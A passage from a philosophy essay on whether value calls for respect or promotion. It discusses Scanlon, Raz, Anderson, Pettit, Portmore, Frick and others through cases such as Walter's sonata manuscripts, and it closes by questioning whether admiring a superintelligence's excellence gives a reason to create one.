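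Piper imagines a man who grew up in one community and now lives and works in two others. He doesn't fit into any of them, and all three have ostracised him, though he understands each better than its own members do. He counts solitude in favour of a way of life, while they count it against. He also values activities that make him face his own mortality. He doubts he could get the others to see his reasons, so he does not try. Piper argues that his values are still rational and make sense to him from a perspective nobody else shares.

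Anderson thinks that social change depends on people being able to conclude that their community is mistaken when its values conflict with their own. People on the community's margins are the most likely to conclude this, and they could not do so if the community's endorsement were what made values rational.

Anderson can answer part of this. Her test is what people would endorse if they followed the rules, which include listening to outsiders and being open to new kinds of reasons, not whether the man's actual neighbours agree with him. An ideal discussion might well vindicate his love of solitude. The participants would not have to want solitude themselves, because Anderson lets people with different ideals and histories care about different things. But this answer does not help if, as Piper supposes, some reasons are available only to someone who has lived his life.

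Piper's alternative is much easier to satisfy. On her account, the outsider can recognise his values as rational if he can explain them by his experiences, cite them as reasons for what he does, and hold them together without contradiction. But a committed racist might be able to do all this, and Piper acknowledges that values that pass her test may still be morally unacceptable. Anderson wants to make the stronger claim that racist contempt is irrational because it could not survive a fair exchange of reasons.

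### Racism and unjust norms

A 1995 review of Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia* argues that her account of rationality cannot rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies. The rules of discussion do exclude its most obvious forms. People who refuse to listen to members of another race deny them equal authority, and people who reject an argument only when a black colleague makes it are not applying reasons consistently.

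Subtler forms of racism are harder to exclude. A committee might invite everyone to speak and try to be fair, yet find some speakers less convincing because of assumptions that nobody on the committee has noticed. Anderson and Pildes describe a book reviewer who interprets a novel in ways that make its author look simple-minded, because she has difficulty imagining him capable of sophistication. She does not realise that she feels contempt for him. Exchanging reasons is a good way to criticise attitudes that people know they have, but it may leave unnoticed ones unchanged. The *Hypatia* review suggests that this failure to rule racism out neatly is also a strength, because it lets Anderson's theory account for the complexity of racism.

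Unjust norms are also a problem for the claim that social norms determine what acts express. A town's custom might require black customers to enter shops by the back door. Most white residents might consider this ordinary good manners, and a shopkeeper who follows the custom might feel no hostility. If local norms determined what his conduct expressed, he could say he was treating his black customers with respect.

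Anderson rejects that conclusion. Piper quotes her as saying that a social order "can be criticized" when it does not give people adequate ways to express attitudes that make sense to them. In the later article, Anderson and Pildes add that when lawmakers deny black people the vote to please white constituents, the law expresses contempt even if none of the lawmakers personally feels it. They describe the standard for interpreting such acts as public and objective, and for laws they call it a matter of "external normative judgment".

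This is the right verdict on the law and the shopkeeper, but it reduces the role of social norms. Local customs explain why using the back door has come to mark people as inferior, but whether the custom is compatible with respect depends on whether a respectful person could accept the reasons for it. Anderson therefore needs some account of what respect requires that does not come from the town's customs. Her rules of discussion supply part of it, because they rest on the assumption that people have equal authority to criticise and propose. A racist who rejects that assumption will not accept the conclusion of the discussion, but this does not show that it is wrong.

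### Scanlon, Raz and Anderson compared

All three philosophers would approve of Ruth visiting Leo in hospital, but they would explain it differently. Scanlon would say that Leo's illness gives Ruth, as his friend, a reason to visit, and that calling friendship valuable means that reasons like this one are good. Raz would say that friendship is valuable and that visiting Leo is a way of engaging with that value. Anderson would start from the fact that it is rational for Ruth to care about Leo, and say that her visit expresses that care.

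They also differ over which responses value calls for and where promotion fits among them.

| | What is basic | Responses to value | Place for promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon | Reasons | Promoting, preserving, admiring, emulating, enjoying, interacting and respecting | Plausible as the main response to pleasure and pain, but secondary to being a good friend in the case of friendship |
| Raz | Values, including the value of people as valuers | Acknowledging and preserving what is valuable, which everyone has reason to do, and engaging with it, which is usually optional | Making valuable things is one way to engage with value. Maximising suits money and opportunities, and numbers can count when several people would benefit |
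| Anderson | Rational attitudes towards people and things | Love, respect, admiration, appreciation, use and others | People should pursue good consequences out of concern for those affected, by means compatible with that concern |

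## Can respect be counted as one more good to promote?

A defender of promotion can answer Scanlon, Raz and Anderson by counting respect among the goods to be promoted. If it is bad when people destroy valuable things or treat one another with contempt, such acts make an outcome worse, and anyone who compares outcomes should count them. The defender hopes to reach the same verdicts as someone who respects a value, while still holding that people should always bring about the best outcome they can.

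### The puzzle about constraints

Suppose five of Walter's cousins have each inherited the only manuscript of a sonata as good as his. They like music no more than he does, and they plan to burn their manuscripts on Saturday. Walter knows that if he burns his own on Friday, the local newspaper will run a scathing story about him, which will scare his cousins out of burning theirs. He has no other way to stop them.

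Someone who accepts a constraint against destroying irreplaceable works will tell Walter not to burn his manuscript. But she objects to burning manuscripts, and if Walter follows her advice, five will be burned instead of one. The puzzle is more troubling when lives are at stake. In *Constraints, you, and your victims*, Steuwer (2023) puts it in terms of rights, asking why we shouldn't keep the number of violations as low as possible if respecting everyone's rights is equally important.

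The puzzle arises even if constraints are not absolute. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) explain in *Deontological ethics* that Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, while others who accept constraints would override them to avoid a catastrophe. But even the more flexible view usually forbids killing one person to prevent five killings.

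Bruns (2021) distinguishes two difficulties. If the point of a constraint is to prevent harm, it seems irrational to obey it when disobeying would prevent more harm of the same kind. A defender can avoid this "rationality paradox" by basing the constraint on something that reducing harm does not promote, but then faces a "value paradox". When five people are about to be murdered, it seems wrong to care about anything except how many of them die.

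Saying that respect is very important does not stop a consequentialist from counting it as one more good to promote. McNaughton and Rawling describe a "consequentialist vacuum cleaner" that can suck up any value an opponent puts forward. A consequentialist can agree that treating people disrespectfully is terrible, and then ask about a case in which treating one person disrespectfully would prevent two others from being treated the same way. On this reasoning, Walter should prefer one manuscript burning to five, whether each burning counts as a loss of 1 or of 1,000.

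### Pettit's argument from universalising

In *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, Pettit argues that people who reject promotion have trouble universalising their moral judgements. To universalise a judgement is to apply it to everyone in relevantly similar circumstances. If it is right for Walter to keep his manuscript, it must be right for anyone in his position, because being Walter makes no moral difference in itself.

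Pettit also holds that judging an act to be right gives a person a reason to prefer that it happen. It would be odd for Walter to approve of keeping his manuscript but say he had no reason to prefer that he keep it. Once he universalises, he must also judge that it is right for each cousin to keep theirs, so he has the same kind of reason to prefer that they do. He cannot satisfy all six preferences, because keeping his manuscript satisfies only the one about himself and burning it satisfies the other five. He could put the preference about his own conduct first only by treating himself as special, which universalising was supposed to rule out.

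Trying to control what other people do is often objectionable in itself, and Pettit acknowledges that this can be a reason to leave them alone. He sets this reason aside by supposing that no other values bear on the case.

Someone who accepts Pettit's argument becomes what he calls a reflexive consequentialist, whose goal is for as many people as possible to follow a certain pattern in their own lives. His examples include a person who thinks the state should violate some rights if that leads to fewer violations overall. Another thinks offenders should get what they deserve, but wants courts to pass occasional exemplary sentences so that fewer offenders escape punishment. Pettit suspects that many people who call themselves non-consequentialists are really reflexive consequentialists. They may never have noticed because they think it very unlikely that they would have to break the pattern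 to promote it.

Pettit thinks non-consequentialists can escape if they treat "right" like "prudent". It may be prudent for Walter to hide his manuscript and prudent for a thief to find out where it is, but neither has a reason to want the other to succeed. Similarly, if an act were "right for Walter", only Walter would have a reason to prefer it, and the same would go for his cousin. They could all agree about what was right for each of them without sharing a reason to want it done.

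Pettit considers this a substantial drawback, though not necessarily a decisive one. When justifying their conduct to one another, people could no longer appeal to anything that everyone should care about. They could only show that others in their position would have found the same kind of act justified. Pettit compares them to patriots of different countries, who understand one another's devotion because each feels something similar for a different country.

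Non-consequentialists have more in common than the comparison suggests. A French patriot need not think that Poland matters, but Walter and his cousins can all recognise that all six sonatas are valuable and that each person has reason not to burn any of them. They have no common instruction to keep the total number of burnings low. Raz, for instance, holds that everyone has reason to respect the same valuable things, and it isn't obvious that morality needs more agreement than that.

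Non-consequentialists have also tried to avoid the relativity. McNaughton and Rawling proposed that each person ought to ensure that he himself does the right thing, and they read this in a way that gives him no reason to want other people to comply. Pettit replied that this builds the same relativity into the grammar. Tom Dougherty, quoted in Philosophy News' *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral*, makes a more promising proposal. He suggests that everyone should prefer, and try to ensure, that nobody kills in order to prevent more killings by others. Everyone can share this aim. The same aim applied to manuscripts would rule out Walter's plan but not his cousins', since only Walter would be burning something to prevent further burnings.

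Dougherty's formulation answers Pettit in the original case, but the puzzle can arise in other cases. Suppose that by burning his manuscript, Walter would stop five people from each burning one to save several others. If the shared aim is to minimize burnings of the forbidden kind, Walter should burn his, since there would then be one such burning instead of five. To avoid this result, a defender of the constraint must again say that some aims call for a response other than promotion.

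### Building respect into the ranking of outcomes

Defenders of promotion can also use agent-relative value, as Hurka did for Ruth and Leo. From a person's own point of view, their destructive acts can then count for more than other people's.

In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Douglas Portmore traces this approach to several philosophers, including Amartya Sen, Michael Smith and himself. On this approach, we first work out what ends an agent should have and then direct her to do what best achieves them. An end need not be something an act causes later. Someone who wants to run achieves that end by running, and Walter can have the end of not burning a manuscript, which he achieves by not burning it.

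Suppose that, from Walter's point of view, burning a manuscript himself has a badness of 10 and each burning by a cousin has a badness of 1. Burning his manuscript would then add 10 and prevent 5, so he should keep it.

The result changes if the later acts are also his. In this version, Walter owns all six manuscripts, and when he is drunk he lights the stove with whatever paper is nearest. If he burns one tonight while sober, the shame will cure him of the habit. Otherwise, he will burn the other five by spring. If each of his own acts counts as a loss of 10, burning one now causes a loss of 10 and prevents a loss of 50. Someone who thinks he should still refuse has to give present acts more weight than future ones, for example by counting a burning tonight as a loss of 60.

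| What counts from Walter's point of view | Cost if he burns one now | Cost if he does not | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every burning counts 1, and his cousins will burn five | 1 | 5 | Burn |
| His own burning counts 10, and his cousins' five count 1 each | 10 | 5 | Keep |
| His own burnings count 10 whenever they happen, and he will burn five later | 10 | 50 | Burn |
| His burning now counts 60, and his five later ones count 10 each | 60 | 50 | Keep |

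The ranking in the last row depends on the time as well as the person. Tonight Walter counts a burning in February as 10, though he knows he will count it as 60 when February comes. This is strange, but a defender of constraints may want this result. As Portmore explains, the constraints that Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* forbid someone to perform an act even to reduce the number of times he himself performs acts of that type.

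With these weights, the constraint is not absolute. Walter should burn his manuscript tonight if that would stop 61 strangers from burning theirs. He should also burn it to prevent seven later burnings of his own, which together count for 70. Many people would welcome a limit like this on the constraint, at least where lives are concerned.

A ranking of outcomes can also account for risk. Portmore considers a rule that allows someone to risk murdering an innocent bystander only if the number of lives saved is at least 1,000 times the probability of killing the bystander. If a woman can spin a wheel that is certain to save 499 people but has a 0.5 probability of killing a bystander, the rule forbids her to spin it, because she would need to save at least 500. A ranking that counts her committing a murder as a loss of 1,000 and each life saved as a gain of 1 gives the same result, because the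 expected loss from spinning is 500 and the gain is only 499.

This is a strong reply to the claim that constraints alone refute the promoting view. Because the weights can vary with the agent and the time, a ranking can reproduce many verdicts that seemed to require respect.

### Pettit on respect that lasts

Pettit defends promotion differently. He thinks consequentialists should rank outcomes by neutral values, which anyone could hold regardless of who they are or whom they are connected to. In his view, a person who honours respect instead of promoting it is really promoting an agent-relative good, her own respectfulness. In his recent work, he treats respect as a neutral good that people can produce only by having a certain disposition.

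Suppose you start a new job and a colleague helps you move into your flat. He may want a favour from you, think that colleagues ought to help one another, or be your friend. In each case he carries the same boxes. But if he is your friend, you also benefit from having someone who would have helped even if it had been raining or you had been in a bad mood. Pettit calls this kind of benefit robust because it depends on what the person would do in other circumstances as well as on what he actually does. Pettit compares it to an air-conditioning system, which keeps a room within a set temperature range and would have done so even if the day had been hotter.

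In *A Conversive Theory of Respect*, Pettit argues that respect is also robust. If Walter lets his neighbour make her own decisions only because he is feeling cheerful, he does not respect her. He has to be disposed to let her decide because she is a capable adult and the decision is hers, and he has to remain so disposed when his mood changes or when letting her decide becomes inconvenient.

So Walter cannot promote respect by working out on each occasion whether treating his neighbour respectfully would do the most good. In *A Morality Fit for Humans*, Pettit (2023) illustrates the alternative with a guard who has to keep people from entering a building by a certain door. The guard can read a book, as long as anyone trying to get in would make a noise and he is ready to respond. Similarly, someone who wants to promote the good can act out of friendship or respect while staying alert to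 signs that something is wrong. She should agree without calculating if a friend asks for help moving to a new flat, but stop and think if the friend asks for help moving a body.

Pettit again uses universalising to show that respect is a neutral good. If I think it valuable that I treat you with respect, and I don't regard myself as special, I must also think it valuable that people in general respect one another. So there is more to promote than pleasure or health, and a world in which people behaved well only when it suited them would lack something important.

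This explains much of what Scanlon and Anderson say about friendship and respect. Pettit also argues that goods such as happiness matter because of our concern for people who exist or will exist, and that we should try to make those people happy rather than increase the number of happy people. That is close to Anderson's claim that Ann's happiness matters because Ann does. A philosopher can therefore defend promotion without accepting the teleological account's claim that only states of affairs have value.

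Pettit doubts that anyone could increase respect by being disrespectful. He points out that this would require changing how other people are disposed to treat one another, not just how they behave. This is a good answer to many simple examples, but not to all cases. Suppose a headteacher humiliates one pupil in front of his class, knowing that this will upset the other children so much that they become disposed to treat one another with real respect from then on. In 2000 Pettit himself insisted that such perverse circumstances were not just abstract possibilities.

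The hardest cases involve other goods besides respect. In one standard example, a surgeon could kill a patient and use his organs to save five others. Pettit calls this kind of case perhaps the toughest challenge for consequentialists. He replies that if life and respect contribute to the good in very different ways, there may be no fact about which option is better. He adds that killing the patient might damage the surgeon's disposition to respect people or undermine a rule that does a lot of good. Even if killing him were best, it might require such a sacrifice from the surgeon that nobody could blame her for refusing.

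These replies make it less likely that the surgeon ought to kill the patient. But they appeal to the surgeon's character, the usefulness of a rule and the burden on her. They don't rely on the idea that the patient's own value forbids her to use him in this way. If she could kill him without any of these side effects, and the options were comparable, Pettit's theory would still favour killing him to promote value, even though respecting his value would rule it out.

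### Löschke on the value of responding well

Jörg Löschke's *Agent-Relative Reasons as Second-Order Value Responses* (2020) offers a different way to base constraints and special loyalties on neutral value. The paper starts from the idea that responding appropriately to something valuable is itself valuable, and that this value is the same from every point of view. Löschke argues that a person who acts on an agent-relative reason is responding to the value of her own appropriate response.

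Suppose Ruth visits Leo in hospital. Anyone can see that Leo's welfare matters and that it is good for Ruth to care about it. But only Ruth can respond to the value of her own caring by going on to care for him. So she has a reason that a stranger lacks, even though neither Leo's welfare nor her concern is more valuable from her point of view than from anyone else's. The account doesn't weight values differently for different people, and Löschke thinks it helps to reconcile consequentialism with its opponents.

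Löschke's explanation resembles Hurka's account of friendship and raises the same worry about self-indulgence that Hurka pressed against Scanlon. Löschke could reply that he is explaining why Ruth has the reason, not describing what she should be thinking.

The account has more difficulty with the case of Walter and his cousins. Walter's keeping his manuscript would be one appropriate response to a valuable thing, and his cousins' keeping theirs would be five. If the right way to value such responses is to bring about as many as possible, Walter should burn his manuscript. To support a constraint, the theory has to imply that Walter should carry out his own appropriate response even when giving it up would lead to more of them. That is plausible, but it means that he respects the value of responding well rather than promoting it.

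Löschke's idea may therefore show that agent-relative reasons can come from neutral value, but it does not show that promotion is the only response such value requires. Scanlon could accept the idea without giving up his main claim.

### Do matching verdicts explain anything?

Suppose someone adjusted the weights until a ranking of outcomes agreed with Harold about every possible war. She could then predict what Harold would say, but she might not have explained why he was right. Similarly, someone who watched a railway station for a year could compile a timetable that matched every departure and still not know why the trains left when they did.

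An example from Portmore shows what an explanation might include. Suppose I give Juan a severe ten-minute headache against his will to spare five other people a mild ten-minute headache each. Even if fifty minutes of mild pain are as bad as ten minutes of severe pain, nobody would have suffered for all fifty minutes. Juan would suffer something worse than any of the five would have, so he can reasonably refuse to let me use him in this way. This reason concerns Juan and what someone could say to him to justify the headache. Assigning a large negative number to my using Juan would also give the right verdict, but we would have to mention Juan again to explain the number.

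Portmore's own theory improves on a bare list of weights because it combines an agent-relative ranking with a Kantian theory of value. In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, he defines deontology as the view that there are constraints grounded in a duty to respect persons, and consequentialism as the view that each agent should choose the outcome she ought to prefer. The two are compatible if respect for persons helps determine what an agent ought to prefer.

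If so, Portmore's theory explains why I should not use Juan, but it starts with respect for persons and derives the ranking of outcomes from it. Anderson could accept much of this, since she too explains the value of outcomes by the value of people. The theory does not support the claim that value calls only for promotion, because it implies that people call for respect before anyone has ranked the outcomes.

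Portmore also uses "teleological" more broadly than Scanlon and Hurka do. He counts a theory as teleological if it allows constraints to be weighed against what an agent could achieve by breaking them. Ross's theory meets this condition, and presumably Raz's does too, but meeting it would not commit Raz to the view that only states of affairs are valuable.

Another problem is that the weights seem to depend on judgements that people had already made without them. If Walter's burning counted 4 rather than 10, he should burn his manuscript to stop his five cousins. The only reason to choose 10 was to avoid that verdict, and the only reason to raise the figure for tonight to 60 was that 10 gave an unwelcome verdict in the case of the stove.

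A defender can fairly reply that everyone, including people who believe in respect, tests moral theories against such judgements. The objection would lose much of its force if the weights had some independent support. Hurka's weights have such support, because Ruth's history with Leo explains why she should grieve for him, worry about him and celebrate with him, as well as why she should not betray him.

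The weight on Walter's own acts fits his other attitudes less well. Suppose he wakes with a hangover and learns that last night either he burned one sonata or strangers burned eight. If his own act counts 10 and each of theirs counts 1, he should hope that the strangers burned eight. But a person who cared about music would surely hope that only one sonata was lost, even if he had burned it, though he might be tempted to hope otherwise to escape the blame. The defender could say that Walter's own acts count for more only while he is deciding what to do, but the figure of 10 would then apply only to the choices it was introduced to explain.

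Stephen Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, argues that constraints do not fit into a theory that grounds all reasons for action in value. He also points out that agent-relative rankings give up the impartiality that attracts many people to consequentialism. Pettit criticised non-consequentialists for giving up the same impartiality. If Walter and his cousins each rank outcomes by different weights, they no longer share an aim, any more than patriots of different countries do. Defenders of promotion can use neutral values to keep a shared aim, or agent-relative values to match common beliefs about constraints, but it is hard to do both.

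### Constraints that do not come from value

McNaughton and Rawling think the puzzle seems difficult only to people who already assume that all moral reasons come from value. They follow Ross, who complained that consequentialists treat our neighbours as if the only morally significant thing about their relation to us were that we might benefit them. I may also have made a promise to a neighbour, owe him money or be married to him, and Ross thought each of these relations could be the basis of a duty. Nina ought to burn her dying neighbour's diaries because she promised him she would. She should not break her promise merely because doing so would lead two other people to keep theirs.

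Promises show that people can have claims on us that do not depend on how much good we produce. Once we accept this, a duty that sometimes leads to a worse outcome is not especially puzzling. McNaughton and Rawling admit that constraints differ from promises, because constraints protect strangers as well as people with whom we have a special relationship. But they suggest that constraints may also depend on a relation. If I torture someone, I stand in a different relation to him than if I fail to stop someone else from torturing him. Another possibility is that all people are already related through their common humanity, and that torture violates this relation. Steuwer also defends constraints by appealing to the relation between an agent and her would-be victims.

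McNaughton and Rawling think constraints are basic and that nobody can derive them from anything deeper, and they do not claim to have proved that there are any. A consequentialist may find this unsatisfying, and her theory has the advantage of fewer basic principles. But she usually treats it as self-evident that we should increase value, and has no deeper argument for that either.

McNaughton and Rawling also reject Thomas Nagel's attempt to base constraints on value, which he developed from the work of Warren Quinn and Frances Kamm. Nagel argues that it is good for people to be inviolable, meaning that nobody may harm them in certain ways even to prevent more such harm to others. A morality without constraints would deny us this valuable status. McNaughton and Rawling reply that it may be good to be inviolable without its being true that we are. The absence of suffering would also be good,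 but people still suffer. And if being inviolable is a good, we would have to weigh it against the harm to the additional people who might suffer because nobody was allowed to protect them by harming someone else. That harm could outweigh the good of being inviolable, which is the result that defenders of constraints wanted to avoid.

This criticism does not apply to Scanlon, Raz or Anderson. In their view, people should respect one another because respect is a fitting response to the value people already have, not because a world with constraints would be better. This is one way value can support a constraint without making the constraint another good outcome.

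Basing constraints on relations between people also leaves out any constraints on how we treat artworks. Leo can have a claim against Ruth, and Juan against me, but a sonata cannot have a claim against Walter. It shares no common humanity with him, and he has promised it nothing. If there is a constraint against burning it for the sake of five others, McNaughton and Rawling would need another explanation. Raz can at least begin to give one, since he thinks we owe respect to whatever is valuable.

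In a later paper, *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, McNaughton and Rawling give value a larger role. They hold that a reason's strength depends on how much value, benefit or harm an act would contribute and, for benefits and harms, on who would receive them. Suppose someone threatens to harm several innocent people unless you harm one. McNaughton and Rawling say the undeserved harm you would inflict counts against your act but here also counts in its favour, because inflicting it is a means of preventing more harm.

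This accounts for the idea that the number of victims matters, but it makes their earlier defence of constraints harder to maintain. If several people would otherwise suffer the same harm, the reason in favour of your act seems stronger than the reason against it. The point about who receives a harm may help when you would have to hurt a friend, but in the standard cases all the potential victims are strangers.

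### What a bystander should hope for

People who agree that Walter should keep his manuscript still disagree about what others should want him to do. The essay *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* distinguishes "quiet" from "robust" deontology. On the quiet view, a constraint matters only to the person deciding whether to break it. A bystander who loves music should hope Walter burns his manuscript, because five sonatas will then survive. On the robust view, she should hope he does what is right and keeps it.

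The quiet view makes constraints look strange, because everyone except Walter would have reason to hope that he acts wrongly. In the case of murder, a bystander would have to think that killing one person to save five is seriously wrong, yet hope that somebody does it. This is close to the relativity Pettit described, in which an act's rightness gives only the agent a reason to prefer it.

The robust view leads to what the essay calls a "new paradox", which in Walter's case runs roughly as follows. Suppose the bystander prefers that Walter keep his manuscript, with the loss of five sonatas, to his burning it and saving the five. She must also greatly prefer that his plan succeed rather than fail, because if he burns his manuscript and his cousins go ahead anyway, five more sonatas are lost, making six in all. If her preferences are consistent, she must then prefer the loss of the cousins'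 five to the loss of all six by an even larger margin than she prefers success to failure. Yet these two outcomes differ by only one sonata, so she has to treat Walter's futile burning of one manuscript as worse than the loss of five.

If the example involved murders instead of burnings, she would have to treat one murder, committed in a failed attempt to prevent five others, as worse than those five. That seems to show too little concern for the five victims.

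This kind of priority is less surprising on the view Bruns defends, on which everyone has the same reasons to respect constraints and people's moral standing takes priority over what might happen to them. A defender of Anderson could instead deny that the bystander needs a single ranking. The bystander might be appalled by what Walter did and relieved that five sonatas survived, and each attitude could be a fitting response to something different. But she still has to choose how to act if, for example, she has the key to Walter's stove and can lock it before he gets there.

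## Does admiring an excellence give a reason to create more of it?

Walter's sonata already exists, and so does Ruth's friend Leo. The arguments about respect have mostly concerned how to treat such things and people once they are here. A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human beings in nearly every intellectual ability, does not exist yet. Someone who thinks people should create one for the sake of its excellence might argue as follows:

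1. A superintelligence would be excellent.
2. What is excellent merits admiration.
3. If something would merit admiration, there is reason to bring it about.
4. So there is reason to create a superintelligence.

This argument does not depend on the machine curing diseases or making money. Those benefits would be reasons to build it, but they would be equally good reasons to build a dull machine that did the same work.

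The first two premises are easy to grant. A machine that could prove theorems no human mathematician could prove would be excellent at mathematics, and people who followed its proofs would have reason to admire them. Scanlon, Raz and Anderson would question the third premise, because it implies that every reason to admire something is also a reason to promote it.

Suppose a geneticist correctly tells Marta and Paul, who had not planned to have children, that any child they had would become one of the greatest violinists of the century. According to the third premise, the child's future playing gives them a reason to have her, and gives everyone else a reason to encourage them. Many people would understand if the news made Marta and Paul reconsider, but fewer would say they had overlooked a reason if the news made no difference to them.

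### Admiration and respect

People say that everyone deserves respect, and also that some people deserve more respect than others. The philosopher Stephen Darwall explained how both can be true in *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977). In *Rethinking Respect*, Lingle describes Darwall's appraisal respect as a positive appraisal of a person or of her excellences of character. People can earn more or less of it, depending on their merit. Recognition respect is a disposition to give something appropriate weight when deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. We owe it equally to all persons because they are persons. I can have recognition respect for a colleague's decision to resign even if I think the decision is foolish.

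Admiration for the violinist would be close to appraisal respect, since it would depend on how well she played. But before she exists, she has no merits to appraise. We can predict that a stranger will deserve thanks if he returns a lost wallet, but that prediction does not by itself give anyone a reason to lose one. Likewise, predicting that the violinist would deserve admiration does not by itself give anyone a reason to create her.

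Courage is a sharper example of the same problem. A firefighter who runs into a burning house merits admiration. If the third premise is true, the courage that a fire would bring out is a reason to start one, though a heavily outweighed reason. Most people would think that an arsonist who cited it had given no reason at all. Hurka's claim that an attitude always has less value than its object suggests the reply that a brave response to a danger cannot make up for the danger. But this reply still counts the courage in the arsonist's favour. A defender of the premise would do better to restrict it to excellences that do not need something bad to respond to, such as skill at mathematics or the violin.

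Recognition respect does not support the premise either. If Marta and Paul have a daughter, they should take her interests and choices seriously, however well she plays. They therefore have a reason to consider carefully beforehand whether they could treat her well, but this does not count in favour of having her.

Lingle thinks Darwall has described the grounds of appraisal respect, not what it consists in. In one of her examples, Stony admires Saint's virtues but does not care at all what she thinks of him, and Lingle doubts that he respects her. Lingle also says she can see that Carolina Herrera is an excellent fashion designer without respecting her as one. On Lingle's own account, to respect someone is to be inclined to take up their perspective because one values it. Her example is Evan, who respects Elizabeth Anderson as a philosopher. When he disagrees with Anderson, he tries to work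 out why she thinks what she does, and he finds himself using her insights in his own papers.

Evan's respect gives him reason to do many things, but they all involve a philosopher who already exists. Lingle's account also shows how admiration can lead to new excellence without supporting the third premise. Evan may write better papers because of Anderson, and a student who admires a great violinist may practise harder. Emulation is on Scanlon's list of responses to value, and it produces more of what the admirer values. The student has a reason to become a better violinist herself, but she could have it without seeing any reason to bring other violinists into the world.

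### Ends that already exist

Kant held that people are ends in themselves. Raz asked how people could be ends if ends are states of affairs that we intentionally bring about by acting, and Kalderon took up his question. On that view of ends, treating a person as an end would mean trying to produce her, even though she already exists. Tucker, who defends Moore, concluded from a similar argument that a person cannot be an end.

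David Velleman avoids this conclusion by using "end" in another sense. In an essay on suicide, revised from a 2008 article in *Ethics*, he says that a person is an end because we ought to care about some things for her sake. Suppose Paul builds a ramp for his mother's wheelchair. His goal is a finished ramp, but he builds it for his mother's sake. She is his end in Velleman's sense, although nothing he does brings her into existence.

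Velleman compares the relation between a person's good and the person to the relation between money and happiness. If money is worth having only for the sake of happiness, someone who makes himself miserable to get rich has made a mistake, because he has sacrificed what made money worth wanting. Similarly, a person's good is worth caring about only out of concern for the person. Velleman considers the objection that money helps to produce happiness, while relieving someone's misery does not help to produce him. He replies that in both cases one concern depends on another, and it makes no sense to serve the dependent concern in a way that defeats the one it depends on, whether or not one thing helps to produce the other.

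Velleman attributes to Kant the view that a person is "a self-existent end", which we should value as something already there, not "as a thing to be brought into existence". The fitting response is respect, which restrains us from violating the person's autonomy. In *Love as a moral emotion* (1999), Velleman applied Kant's theory to love. He thinks that love is also a response to the value of a person whom we vividly perceive as real. Love lowers our emotional defences against her, while respect restrains our self-interest, and neither response is possible towards a person who does not exist.

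On this account, an excellence also adds nothing to someone's value as a person. Velleman thinks that when we say we love someone for a quality such as a crooked smile, the smile only alerts us to the person behind it, who would be just as valuable if the smile were straight. He thinks people deserve to be appreciated one at a time, without comparison. On this view, Marta and Paul's daughter would have the value of a person whether she became a great violinist or a bad one. If a superintelligence were a person, it would have the same value, and its intellect would not make it more of an end than anyone else. Someone who wanted to create it because it would be much more intelligent than a human being would have to appeal to some other kind of value.

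Scanlon similarly thinks that appreciating the value of human life is mainly a matter of seeing reasons not to destroy human lives, to protect them, and to want them to go well. Many of these reasons come from concern for the person whose life it is. None of them is a reason to create more lives. A childless doctor who spends her career protecting her patients shows no lack of appreciation for human life.

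Still, the fact that we should respect people who exist does not show that we have no reason to create others. Adams was right that couples may have children partly because they value human life. Scanlon can accept this, since he says only that appreciating the value of life is "primarily" a matter of respect. But he must deny that couples who do not want a child are failing to respond to something that calls for a response.

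Velleman's theory of value leaves some room for reasons to create. In *A Right of Self-Termination?* he says that to be valuable is to be something people ought to value in some way, such as by respecting, loving, admiring, wanting or treasuring it. Since we can want things that do not exist, we have to ask which valuable things we ought to want before they exist, and which we ought to value only in ways that have to wait until they do.

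### Reasons that depend on someone existing

Johann Frick gives a more precise account of reasons that are conditional in this way. He developed it in his Harvard thesis, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014), supervised by Scanlon and Frances Kamm, and published a version of it as *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020).

Frick defends two common beliefs about having children. If a child's life would be so full of suffering that it would not be worth living, that is a strong moral reason not to create her. But if her life would be worth living, that fact alone is no moral reason to create her. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. Frick quotes John Broome, who argued against it for almost fifteen years and admitted that he still found it attractive. Broome pointed out that when we judge the value of safer roads, we count the people whose lives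 are saved but routinely ignore their descendants, whose total well-being will eventually be far greater.

Frick thinks earlier defenders of the asymmetry went wrong by asking whose well-being matters without questioning the assumption that well-being is something to promote. Some, for example, counted only the well-being of people who already exist. Anyone who treats a value as something to promote is committed to what Frick calls the Transfer Thesis, the claim that if there is reason to increase the extent to which existing beings have some feature, there is also reason to create new beings who have it. The argument for creating a superintelligence rests on a similar inference, from the thought that excellence is good in those who have it to the conclusion that we have reason to create more beings with it.

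Frick shows that the Transfer Thesis is implausible for many values. We have reason to treat one another justly, but it would be absurd to have children so that there could be more just relationships. If that were a reason, the demands of justice would have no limit, because however justly people behaved, they could always create more people to treat justly. He says the same of liberty, loyalty, gratitude and health, among other values. He also points out that we promote something by causing the world to contain more instances of it, so we can promote only properties, like wisdom, or kinds, like bears, and not a particular being, such as Scanlon or Baloo the bear.

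Frick models his alternative on promises. If I promise to walk your dog tomorrow, I have a reason to walk it. If I know I won't be able to walk it, I have a reason not to promise. But being able to keep the promise is no reason to make it. Likewise, a climber on Everest needs a working oxygen mask, so lacking one is a reason not to climb, but having one is no reason to climb.

Frick applies the same structure to procreation with a conditional reason:

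*I have a moral reason to ensure that (if I create someone, her life is at least worth living).*

The brackets mean that the reason is to make the whole conditional true, which I can do either by creating nobody or by creating someone whose life is worth living. Frick adds two rules for deriving simpler reasons from this one. By the first, once I have created a child and can no longer change that fact, I have a reason to make her life worth living. By the second, if any child I created would unavoidably have a life not worth living, I have a reason not to create one. Neither rule yields a reason to create a happy child, because someone who has no children has already complied with the original reason.

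Frick supports this with a claim close to Anderson's, that people's well-being matters because people matter. People matter, he says, because they have certain properties, such as being able to choose ends. Someone who never exists has no properties. So if Marta and Paul remain childless, there is no violinist whose lack of happiness anyone should regret. Frick adapts a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett to say that we have reason to deplore a person's lack of happiness, but not "a situation where happiness lacks a person".

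On Frick's view, if a superintelligence had moral status, its makers would have a reason to make sure that its existence was worth having, and a reason not to create it if they could not. The happiness it might enjoy would not be a reason to create it.

### Objections to Frick

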